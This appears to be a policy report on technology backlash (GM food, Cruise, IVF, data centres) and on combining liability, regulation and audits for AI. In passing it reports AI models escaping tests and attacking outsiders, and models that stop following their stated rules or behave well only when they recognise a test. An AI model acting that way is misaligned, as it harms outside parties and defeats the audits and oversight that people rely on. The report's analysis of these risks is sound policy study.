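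Two events later that year changed the public mood. In March, the British government admitted that "mad cow" disease had probably spread to people, after years of assuring them that beef was safe. In the autumn, shipments of American soya arrived containing a mix of ordinary beans and beans modified to survive a weedkiller. Soya is an ingredient in many processed foods, so shoppers couldn't easily avoid it. The new beans made weeding easier for American farmers and earned money for Monsanto, which sold both the seed and the weedkiller, but they gave European shoppers no noticeable benefit.

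This fits the accounts based on trust and on gains and losses better than one based on accidents, because no GM food had hurt anyone, and the disaster that destroyed people's trust in food regulators did not involve genetic modification.

In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals of genetically modified (GM) products until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them. The EU had last approved a GM crop in 1998, and it approved nothing more until May 2004, when it allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn under stricter laws.

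Companies cut back GM research during the pause. *Review of GMOs under Research and Development and in the Pipeline in Europe* (Lheureux, Libeau-Dulos and colleagues, 2003), a review for the European Commission, found that applications for field trials had fallen by 76% since 1998 and that 61% of the companies surveyed had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business to the United States.

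But public spending on GM safety research rose. The EU put about €70 million into 81 projects on the safety of GM organisms between 1985 and 2000, then spent another €200 million on GM research from 2001 to 2010, much of it on safety. The results were reassuring, but few European farmers were using the technology. One kind of insect-resistant maize, approved in 1998, is still the only GM crop they grow commercially, most of it in Spain.

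### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permission from two California agencies to carry passengers without a driver. Its cars had already annoyed the city by blocking streets and fire engines. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the lights, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car.

The Cruise car hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, thought a human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

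An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew a Cruise car had dragged a woman before the company briefed officials the next day. Managers were preoccupied with press reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. In the briefings they played, or tried to play, a 45-second video and didn't mention the dragging, expecting the video to show it. In three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Journalists saw only a shorter clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

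California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of not disclosing that its car had dragged a pedestrian. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise stopped driverless rides everywhere and that its chief executive and other senior managers left.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise and GM hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead them. The firm did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

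After the crash, Cruise at first spent more on safety. It recalled 950 cars to correct how they responded to a collision and paid for outside reviews, although it also laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016, and this ended Cruise's safety work on robotaxis. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash may only have hastened the decision.

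Cruise lost its permit after concealing bad news, but robotaxis survived. Regulators could tell Cruise apart from its main rival, Waymo, which continued to carry passengers in San Francisco and raised $5.6 billion in October 2024.

### Fertility treatment in Britain

IVF had most of the qualities that Slovic's theory associates with fear. When the first IVF baby was born in Oldham in 1978, the method was new, few people understood it, and critics warned of embryo farms and designed children. Many people also objected on religious or moral grounds to research that destroyed human embryos.

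In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. Its 1984 report proposed a licensing authority with the power to inspect and close clinics, and a ban on keeping embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Although the limit was a compromise between people who wanted no research and people who wanted few restrictions, it was easy to understand and inspectors could check it.

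Opposition continued after the report. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, and only delaying tactics by its opponents stopped it from becoming law. Doctors and scientists then set up a voluntary licensing body that followed Warnock's main proposals, and patients and researchers campaigned together. Days before the decisive vote in April 1990, a London team reported pregnancies from embryos it had tested to avoid inherited diseases. Members of parliament voted 364 to 193 in support of research, and the statutory regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, began licensing clinics in 1991.

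Investment in IVF and its safety grew together. Britain's fertility regulator pressed clinics to transfer one embryo at a time, because twins and triplets are riskier for mother and babies. By its figures, multiple births fell from 28% of IVF births in the 1990s to 6% in 2019. In 2023, about one in 32 British babies was born through IVF.

The most obvious difference between IVF and GM soya is that the people who took the medical risks of IVF also wanted the babies, and nobody else had to use it. The regulator could also refuse a licence, which is close to the power that Slovic's students found most reassuring. IVF had no equivalent of the Cruise cover-up, and a scandal in 1985 might well have changed the outcome.

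### When the fear of a backlash makes companies more careful

In the running example, the effect of a possible backlash on safety spending depends on whether the developer can prevent the backlash by being careful. If customers would turn against the developer only after its own accident, it has more to lose and spends more on safety, as it did under the transparency law.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the government will ban the model soon after its release because of a rival's accident, whatever the developer does. Safety work is useful only in the 70% of cases where the model stays on sale. The developer's stake falls from $2 billion to $1.4 billion, so the developer spends 100 · ln 1.4, or about $34 million. If the model is not banned, the risk of an accident is 7.1%, compared with 5% before. These numbers are illustrative.

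Waymo's position was like the first developer's, because it could keep its permit by behaving better than Cruise. American nuclear operators were closer to the second developer's position, because the public blamed all of them for one company's accident. They restored some of the incentive by inspecting one another. GM seed companies in Europe had no such option, because improving their own safety work could not restore the trust in regulators that people had lost over "mad cow" disease.

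### Whether early safety rules prevent a backlash

Early rules did not stop the public from turning against nuclear power, GM crops or Cruise's driverless cars. The United States licensed nuclear plants from the start, and a 1957 law, the Price-Anderson Act, provided for compensation to accident victims. Europe had regulated GM crops for six years when the first GM soya arrived. Cruise needed permits and had to report its crashes. These cases don't give much support to the argument, common among supporters of regulation, that governments should set strict rules early, before an accident turns people against a technology. Those who make it often cite British fertility treatment.

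The quality of the rules may matter more than their timing. Until the mid-1970s, the agency that regulated American nuclear plants was also responsible for promoting them, and the presidential commission thought its successor still sometimes put the industry's convenience first. European regulators examined whether GM crops were safe, but many shoppers wanted to know what was in their food and to be able to refuse it. The 2004 labelling rules addressed that complaint, but too late to bring back the companies or win over most farmers.

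Studying only famous backlashes can also mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 new technologies have weak early rules, 20 have strict ones, and a tenth of each group meets a backlash. Someone who studies only the ten backlashes will find that eight had weak rules and may conclude that weak rules caused them, even though backlashes were equally common under strict rules. Researchers can also wrongly blame strict rules for public opposition, because governments tend to regulate early when people are already afraid.

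Comparing the same technology in two countries avoids some of these problems. The United States never created a national licensing authority for fertility clinics, yet IVF accounts for more than 2% of births there. American food regulators only asked GM seed companies to consult them voluntarily, and by 2004 farmers were planting modified seed on 85% of the country's soya fields. In both comparisons, the country with looser rules accepted the technology about as readily as the stricter one, or more so. But Americans had not recently learned that their government was wrong about the safety of beef, so even the comparison on crops can't show what looser rules would have done in Europe.

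## How backlash against AI can be anticipated

The signs before Europe's rejection of GM food are easy to see now, but a government making decisions about AI has to spot such signs while it can still act on them. David Collingridge explained why that is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. One of Collingridge's examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from unsealed roads.

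AI data centres show both halves of the dilemma. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), American developers are building 58 gigawatts of capacity, nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts already operating. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, but most of those pledges affect only projects that haven't started.

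Collingridge didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem, and advised governments to prefer choices they could easily reverse. Anticipating backlash can still give governments more time to respond. They have seven main methods for doing so.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated polling | The same question, put to a representative sample at intervals | How many people hold a view, and whether the number is rising |
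| Tracking of disputes | Planning decisions, court filings, protests, local news | Where opposition has formed and what it has stopped |
| Incident databases | Reports of accidents and near misses | Kinds of failure that recur |
| Citizens' assemblies and other deliberation | Members of the public, evidence, and time to argue | What people think once they know more, and why |
| Technology assessment | Expert studies of a technology's likely effects | Who stands to gain and lose |
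| Scenario exercises | An invented crisis, and the officials who would handle it | Gaps in the plans |
| Forecasting | Precise questions with a deadline | Probabilities |

### What polls pick up and miss

Americans are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% said it was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Question wording affects the numbers, but *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

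International surveys by the polling firm Ipsos have generally found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

General survey questions about AI gave little warning of the fight over data centres. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes them feel more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Local opposition to data centres grew rapidly while that share was stable.

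A narrower question, about data centres near people's homes, was better for anticipating backlash. *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that 75% of Americans said in August 2026 that they would oppose one near their home, up from a roughly even split a year earlier. But comparing figures from different pollsters is risky. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49% opposed and 30% neutral in a survey that ended in March, while a Quinnipiac poll from the same month found 65% opposed (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, 2026). People without a firm view probably account for some of that gap.

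Pollsters can also ask what would change people's minds. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of respondents said they would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. These answers give officials a reason to monitor electricity bills.

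### Wide worry and strong feeling

Opinion turns into backlash only if opponents care enough to act. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The poll ended in early June, before the summer's incidents with rogue agents, so the 6% figure may have risen.

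Politicians can often ignore wide but shallow worry. Suppose that in a hypothetical congressional district of 300,000 voters, 70% worry about AI, but only 1% of the worried would change their vote because of it. That is 2,100 votes, or 0.7% of the total. In a hypothetical town of 3,000 voters, 300 people who would vote solely on a proposed data centre make up 10%. New Brunswick, New Jersey, is much larger, but when more than 300 people came to a council meeting in a room built for 80, the council unanimously blocked a small data centre less than two weeks after the plan became public. Jefferson Public Radio's *AI Data Center Backlash Goes Local* (2026) describes the meeting.

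The best signs of how strongly people feel are actions that require them to give something up, such as time, money or a vote they would rather have used for something else. The November 2026 midterm elections gave mixed evidence. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) notes that voters elected several candidates who had promised to slow data centre construction, but that local data centres had no consistent effect on how rural counties voted. Donations are also hard to interpret. Birnbaum reports that AI investors and executives put tens of millions of dollars into the midterms to elect friendly candidates, which shows how seriously the industry takes the threat but is little evidence of how strongly voters feel.

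A boycott would be a clearer sign. In 1995, German drivers avoided Shell's petrol stations over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil-storage buoy, in the Atlantic. Shell dropped the plan within weeks. Nothing similar has happened to the main AI products, which people keep using even when they distrust them.

### Refusals, protests and lawsuits

Local refusals to host data centres are the strongest evidence of a backlash so far. More than 300 American cities, towns and counties have banned or paused data centre construction. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) counts 843 opposition groups, and 142 protests in 42 states on one weekend in July. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) estimates that, after sustained local opposition, developers cancelled projects worth at least $260 billion in the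 first nine months of the year, including about half of all contested projects.

The trackers agree that opposition is large but differ on its extent. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes delayed projects, while the research firm Relae, whose figures McLaren reports, counts only projects that opponents stopped.

| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Value ($ billion) |
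|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | 130 |
| Data Center Watch, in Tom's Hardware | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | 68 |
| Relae, in McLaren | July to September | Stopped | 16 | 64 |
| Heatmap News | July to September | Cancelled | Not given | About 130 |

Heatmap's total is twice Relae's for the same three months, and even Heatmap's may be too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. A government should therefore follow one tracker over time rather than combine figures from several to establish a trend. Relae's count, for example, rose from seven projects in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 a year later.

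Tracking gave early warning in this case. By the end of March, Data Center Watch had recorded proposals for statewide pauses in 14 states, and Maine had come within one House vote of a ban. In July, New York became the first state to impose a pause, on state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. Anyone following only Pew's question would have seen no change. But this is one success, chosen with hindsight, and data centres are still being built. Cleanview found that construction starts fell by 28% in the third quarter, but October was their second-biggest month on record.

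Opposition to AI itself is at an earlier stage than opposition to the buildings. The Team Human campaign asks people to sign a call for a global slowdown through international agreements, and the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, is due to deliver the signatures to lawmakers. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* advertises support from online creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total. That figure indicates how many people the campaign might reach, with many counted more than once, but not how many agree. The creators joined for different reasons. One mentions AI models that escaped a test and hacked a company, another the environment, and a third misinformation. Such a coalition can grow fast, but a government couldn't satisfy it with a single reform.

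On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. The groups also say they had to divert resources from other work, which matters because the law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property themselves.

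A few committed people can file a lawsuit, so the nonprofit groups' suit against AI companies is weak evidence of public anger unless a judge grants the order they seek. Lawsuits by elected officials are better evidence, since officials have to consider voters. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states sued the company in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

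### Incident records, expert studies and forecasts

Incident databases can reveal a danger before it causes an accident that makes headlines. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash, but United had warned only its own pilots. The United States then set up a confidential system, run by NASA, through which crews from every airline can report near misses.

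AI lacks a reliable database of incidents. The public AI Incident Database relies heavily on news stories, so it misses incidents that companies don't disclose, and its count can rise because journalists are paying more attention. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among its research priorities. Even a perfect database would show only where harm is likely, and backlash can occur without recorded harm. A database of injuries from GM food would have been empty in 1996, just before the public turned against the food.

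Technology assessment is broader and covers who gains and who loses from a technology. The US Congress had its own office for this from 1972 until 1995, when it closed the office to save money. The office's 1987 report on public perceptions of biotechnology found that Americans saw risks in genetic engineering but mostly expected it to improve their lives, which fits their later acceptance of GM crops. Such studies take a long time, however, and legislators can ignore them.

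Scenario exercises test officials' readiness rather than predict what will happen. In 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to a flu pandemic in Cygnus. The exercise exposed serious gaps, including in social care, and officials still hadn't closed many of them when Covid-19 arrived. For AI, an exercise might start with an agent that has shut down a hospital's computers and a developer that won't say whether other hospitals are at risk.

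Forecasters give probabilities that people can later check against what happened. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In March 2026, a useful question would have been whether any state would pause large data centres by the end of the year. If one did, a forecaster who said 80% would score (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and one who said 50% would score 0.25. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments showed that some people consistently beat others at questions like this, mostly over periods of a year or less. Forecasters have much less evidence when the question is whether an accident nobody has seen before will turn the public against AI.

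### Letting people argue it out

In the summer of 2003, the British government tried large-scale public deliberation with GM Nation, a debate on genetically modified crops run by an independent board. It involved some 600 local meetings and drew about 37,000 questionnaire responses. Because participants in the open debate were self-selected, the board also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue. They met twice in small groups, with time to read about it in between.

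The board reported that people were uneasy about GM crops, few wanted them grown soon, and many distrusted both the government and the companies. More than half of those who sent in questionnaires never wanted the crops grown in Britain. *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) checked these results against a representative survey. The survey confirmed the unease but found less outright opposition. A little over a third of people opposed GM food, and about as many were neither for nor against it.

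GM Nation came too late to anticipate the backlash, since European approvals had already been frozen for years. Its results showed the direction of public opinion correctly but overstated its strength, as open meetings usually do. The debate was most useful for the reasons participants gave. Regulators had been asking whether the crops were safe, while many participants wanted to know who would profit and whether anyone would tell them the truth if something went wrong. In March 2004 the government approved one type of GM maize, with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

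Random selection gives a more representative result. In 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly of 99 people, chosen to reflect the population, spent five weekends considering abortion. Of its voting members, 64% supported access without restriction as to reason. Many politicians thought the public was much less liberal than this, but in the 2018 referendum 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban.

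Assemblies are expensive, so researchers have begun to test whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had an agent interview each person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while another AI system drafted a policy. The experiment compared three ways for 746 people to divide an AI safety budget: through such an agent, by joining the discussion themselves, and by giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone.

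People liked speaking for themselves best and the single system least. Being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between those two and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But the other members of each discussion were AI agents playing invented people, so the study doesn't show how real opponents would react.

The researchers also ran nearly 6,000 discussions among simulated people to find out what gives an agent influence. They compared the budget each person wanted with the one the group adopted, and scored the similarity by subtracting half the sum of the percentage-point differences from 100. Someone who wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 would score 80 if the group split it equally. Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or cooperate less, and when they spoke later. People who know how to instruct an agent could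 therefore gain influence over those who don't.

An earlier result is more worrying for efforts to anticipate backlash. When simulated people discussed open-ended policies, their agents agreed at the first opportunity, and the researchers had to switch to dividing a fixed budget to produce any real disagreement. GM Nation was useful because people objected to the question itself, and agents that agree so readily could miss that kind of objection.

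### Which grievances safer AI would answer

Better reliability and control would address only some of what people dislike about AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous agents doing so. In its March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Among opponents of a local data centre, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026).

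| Grievance | What better reliability and control would do | What might answer it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and loss of control | Reduce the cause directly | |
| Criminals using AI | Help if the developer can restrict users, since an agent that obeys everyone also obeys criminals | Policing, and better defences for likely targets |
| Lost jobs | Possibly make it worse, because employers can replace more people with a system they can rely on | Retraining, income support, taxes |
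| Electricity prices | Nothing, and extra monitoring uses more power | Making data centres pay for their own grid connections |
| Concentration of power | Possibly make it worse, because an obedient system strengthens whoever controls it | Competition law, public oversight |

The grievances also affect one another. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways. Someone who has lost work to a chatbot may be quicker to see an AI accident as proof that the whole industry is reckless. In July a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. The bill doesn't address safety, but it may do more to calm local opposition than any audit would.

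### What to decide before an accident

After a serious accident, officials have to act within days, with poor information and an angry public. They can settle several questions beforehand.

The first question is who investigates incidents. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board does. It is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, so it can blame the regulator, and courts can't use its reports as evidence in damages cases, which makes it easier for witnesses to be frank. When Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a test run by AISI, the institute investigated its own test. An advance plan could name a different investigator for such cases.

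A plan can also set in advance what investigators publish and when. International aviation rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days. For AI, that report might cover what the system did, who was affected and whether similar systems are still running, but leave out details that would help attackers. A fixed date protects officials from the suspicion that they are holding back bad news. Having investigators publish the report also means the company doesn't choose what to reveal, a choice Cruise handled badly.

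Some rules can tighten automatically. After fracking caused small earthquakes near Blackpool in 2011, the British government required companies to pause whenever they triggered a tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more. The rule stopped work at a Lancashire site several times in 2018. But it didn't win over the public, and after a tremor of magnitude 2.9 in August 2019 the government halted fracking throughout England. An AI rule would also be harder to write, because anyone with a seismometer can detect a tremor, but often only the developer knows that an agent has left its test environment. If reporting an incident triggers a suspension, developers have a reason not to look for incidents, so the penalty for hiding one has to be worse than the suspension.

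Announcing the consequences of an accident early can prevent accidents as well as calm people afterwards. In the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, suppose the developer knows that a serious accident will lead to a suspension costing it $1 billion. It then stands to lose $3 billion instead of $2 billion, so it spends about $110 million on safety instead of $69 million, and the risk falls from 5% to 3.3%. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the government will go through with the suspension, it spends about $92 million and the risk is 4%. If the government decides on the suspension only after the accident, the developer loses just as much from the suspension, but the risk of that accident was not reduced.

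### When anticipation becomes managing opinion

Anything that helps a government respond to opposition can also help it, or a company, get around it. Brian Wynne argued in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006) that institutions often consult the public to regain its trust without questioning their own plans. On this view, a government that studies backlash has already decided that the technology will go ahead and that the public is the obstacle.

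The market for data on protests lends this objection some support. Heatmap sells its tracking as market intelligence, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) offers updates on the "political risks" of data centre projects. A developer that learns from such data that a town objects to its water use could redesign the cooling system, but it could equally use the data to find a town where nobody has organised yet.

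Governments that don't look for people's objections to AI will learn of them only from the backlash. When they do look, they can publish what they find, give the work to a body that doesn't also promote AI, and state beforehand which results would lead them to change or drop a plan. Data Center Watch reports that some local governments have gone further and now pause data center construction before any developer has proposed a project, to give themselves time to write rules on land, water and electricity while those rules are still easy to change.

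## How the tools work in combination

A government can tell companies in advance how careful to be, or it can let victims claim damages afterwards. The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, proposed four tests for choosing between them:

1. Who knows more about the risk? If the company knows more than officials do, liability works better, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company.
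2. Can the company pay for the harm? If it can't, it will take too little care, and a rule works better.
3. Will anyone sue? A company that expects to escape lawsuits also takes too little care.
4. What does each system cost to run? Officials have to enforce a rule all the time, whereas courts have work to do only after somebody gets hurt.

| Test | Wrong dose from the hospital assistant | Agent that causes a disaster |
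|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The firm knows its product best, which favours liability | The developer knows its own model best, but nobody has much experience of such disasters |
| Ability to pay | Usually enough, which favours liability | Often too little, which favours a rule |
| Chance of a lawsuit | High for a serious injury, which favours liability | Low if victims can't trace the harm or nobody is left to sue, which favours a rule |
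| Running costs | Few serious cases reach court, which favours liability | Only a few companies train frontier models, so a rule is affordable |

Liability is therefore mostly the better tool for everyday errors, and rules are mostly the better tool for disasters. Shavell similarly concluded that liability should control ordinary accidents, and that much of the control of serious hazards to health or the environment should come from rules. But liability works poorly when an error costs each person very little. A traveller who loses $200 because a chatbot misstated a refund policy won't sue, even if the same mistake costs a million other travellers $200 each.

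Court cases and investigations of AI incidents are both expensive. A day in a California court costs about $10,500 in staff time, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided for free, according to an article posted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

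### Why a mixture can beat either tool

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators don't know exactly how dangerous each company is, so they set the same rule for all. Liability varies with the danger each company poses, but it deters too little when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or victims don't sue.

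Two developers with the risk formula from the running example illustrate this, using hypothetical numbers. An accident at one would cost society $10 billion, and an accident at the other would cost $2.5 billion. Victims win compensation only half the time, and the developers have no other reason to be careful. The total cost to society, including expected accident losses, is lowest when the more dangerous developer spends $230 million on safety and the other spends $92 million. That total is $522 million.

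| Policy | More dangerous developer spends ($ million) | Less dangerous developer spends ($ million) | Total cost to society ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 161 | 22 | 583 |
| The best single minimum, without liability | 183 | 183 | 567 |
| Liability and a minimum of $92 million | 161 | 92 | 553 |

In combination, the minimum raises spending at the less dangerous developer, and the threat of lawsuits keeps the more dangerous developer's spending well above that minimum.

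Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that liability and safety regulation can be worth combining even when every company can pay damages and every victim sues, because under negligence a company has to guess how much care a court will later consider reasonable.

Suppose the developer in the running example can pay the full $10 billion and thinks the court's standard is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $460 million. Its guess is right on average, since the midpoint is $230 million. If it spends x, the chance that it falls short is 1 − x/460, so it minimises:

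x + (1 − x/460) · 1,000 · e^(−x/100)

The developer spends too little, about $204 million, because there is a good chance that a court would accept even less care. If the law sets a minimum of $130 million and courts never accept less than that, the developer knows that the court's standard is between $130 million and $460 million, and it spends $230 million.

A minimum of $230 million would push the developer to invest about $258 million. Kolstad and colleagues therefore advise governments to set the minimum below the best level for society when companies also face liability. Precision matters little in this example, because with either no minimum or one of $230 million, society's costs are within $4 million of the ideal.

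If the developer instead knew that the standard was between $200 million and $260 million, it would spend $260 million to be sure of meeting it, and a legal minimum would do no good. Kolstad and colleagues expect wide uncertainty with new technologies, such as genetic engineering in their example, and AI developers have few court decisions to go by. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, noted that the argument needs one further, mild assumption. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* adds that combining liability and regulation can also be best when money can't fully compensate the victim, as when someone dies.

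### Adding subsidies and fines

Liability and subsidies can also make up for each other's limits. When the developer has only $5 billion to pay damages, liability alone leads it to spend $161 million. A 50% subsidy alone leads it to spend $139 million. With both, it minimises 0.5x + 500 · e^(−x/100) by spending 100 · ln 10, or $230 million, of which it pays half.

The combination works because the developer bears half of the harm and half of the cost of preventing it, so it weighs them in the same proportion as society does. If the developer grew rich enough to pay the full $10 billion for the harm and still received the subsidy, it would spend $300 million on prevention, about $70 million too much. A government that adds a new tool therefore has to check how it interacts with the existing ones.

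Liability also makes a standard easier to enforce. If the developer would lose only $2 billion in an accident, a government that catches half of violations needs a fine of about $162 million to enforce spending of $230 million. If the developer would lose $5 billion, complying costs it only $19 million more than ignoring the rule, so a fine of about $39 million is enough.

### How one tool supplies another

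A transparency law can produce evidence for lawsuits. If a developer promises in its published framework to test agents without internet access and then skips that precaution, a victim's lawyer can argue that the developer itself considered the precaution reasonable.

Technical standards help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. The Consumer Attorneys of California, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), say that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. A standard stricter than developers' common practice could keep judges from accepting that practice as reasonable care.

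Standards committees need sound tests, and publicly funded research can supply them. The Alignment Project's study of midtraining, for example, found that its models kept endorsing their charter of rules after they had stopped following it. A standard that only required companies to ask a model about its rules would therefore not show whether the model follows them.

Insurers could use audit results to set premiums, much as the insurer of American nuclear plants uses its own inspections. But this depends on the quality of the tests used in the audits. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, auditors, insurers and judges may all rely on the same wrong result.

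### Where the tools get in each other's way

Fear of lawsuits can make companies less candid. If an engineer writes that a $1 million precaution would prevent $10 million of expected harm, and the company doesn't take it, the memo comes close to proving negligence. The company's lawyers may prefer that nobody does the calculation, just as lawyers for hacked companies sometimes kept investigators' findings out of written records. But a court may also consider it negligent not to test at all.

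A government can encourage candour by keeping certain reports out of court, as the United States does with the findings of its air-crash investigators, but this makes it harder for victims to prove their case. A narrower rule could protect a company's voluntary report of a near miss while still letting victims demand the underlying records.

Safe harbours create a different conflict, because their legal protection gives a company a reason to meet the stated standard but may remove its reason to do more. The table shows what the developer with $5 billion would do if the standard required $100 million of safety spending. As in the earlier negligence example, the figures leave out repairs and lost customers.

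| Legal effect of meeting the standard | Safety spending ($ million) | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | 2% |
| Victims win a fifth fewer cases | 139 | 2.5% |
| Victims win half as many cases | 100 | 3.7% |
| Victims can't win | 100 | 3.7% |

If the standard required spending $230 million, full protection would instead raise spending from $161 million to $230 million. A generous safe harbour therefore needs a demanding standard, but no committee yet knows how to write such a standard for controllability.

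Overlapping duties also take up staff time. A developer may have to report the same incident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours, on different forms. Explaining what went wrong often requires the same people who should be fixing it.

### What became of California's safe harbour

California's SB 813 began in March 2025 as a generous safe harbour. The state's Attorney General would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the victim could have won damages only for intentional misconduct. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

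Supporters argued that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency, and that legal protection would persuade companies to take part. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis objected that a certified developer would have little economic reason to do more than the minimum. Certifiers competing for clients would also be tempted to lower their standards.

The protection would have extended to companies that used a certified system. The analysis described a firm that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the firm or the developer for negligence. A firm would also have had a reason not to look for faults, because knowing about them might make the harm seem intentional.

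Legislators weakened the protection in stages:

- In spring 2025, they replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. Victims could overcome it with evidence, and it no longer covered companies that merely used the system.
- By January 2026, they had removed the presumption.
- In July 2026, they added a clause that made an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit without letting it settle the case, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

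Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". No company has to hire one. The audits defined in the bill examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so passing one is little evidence of how a model behaves.

The law therefore avoids fixing companies' effort at a minimum level, but it also gives them little reason to seek an audit, because courts could already consider this kind of evidence. Customers or insurers might still ask for one. To limit duplicate work, the law directs the agency to accept reports prepared for similar rules where practicable.

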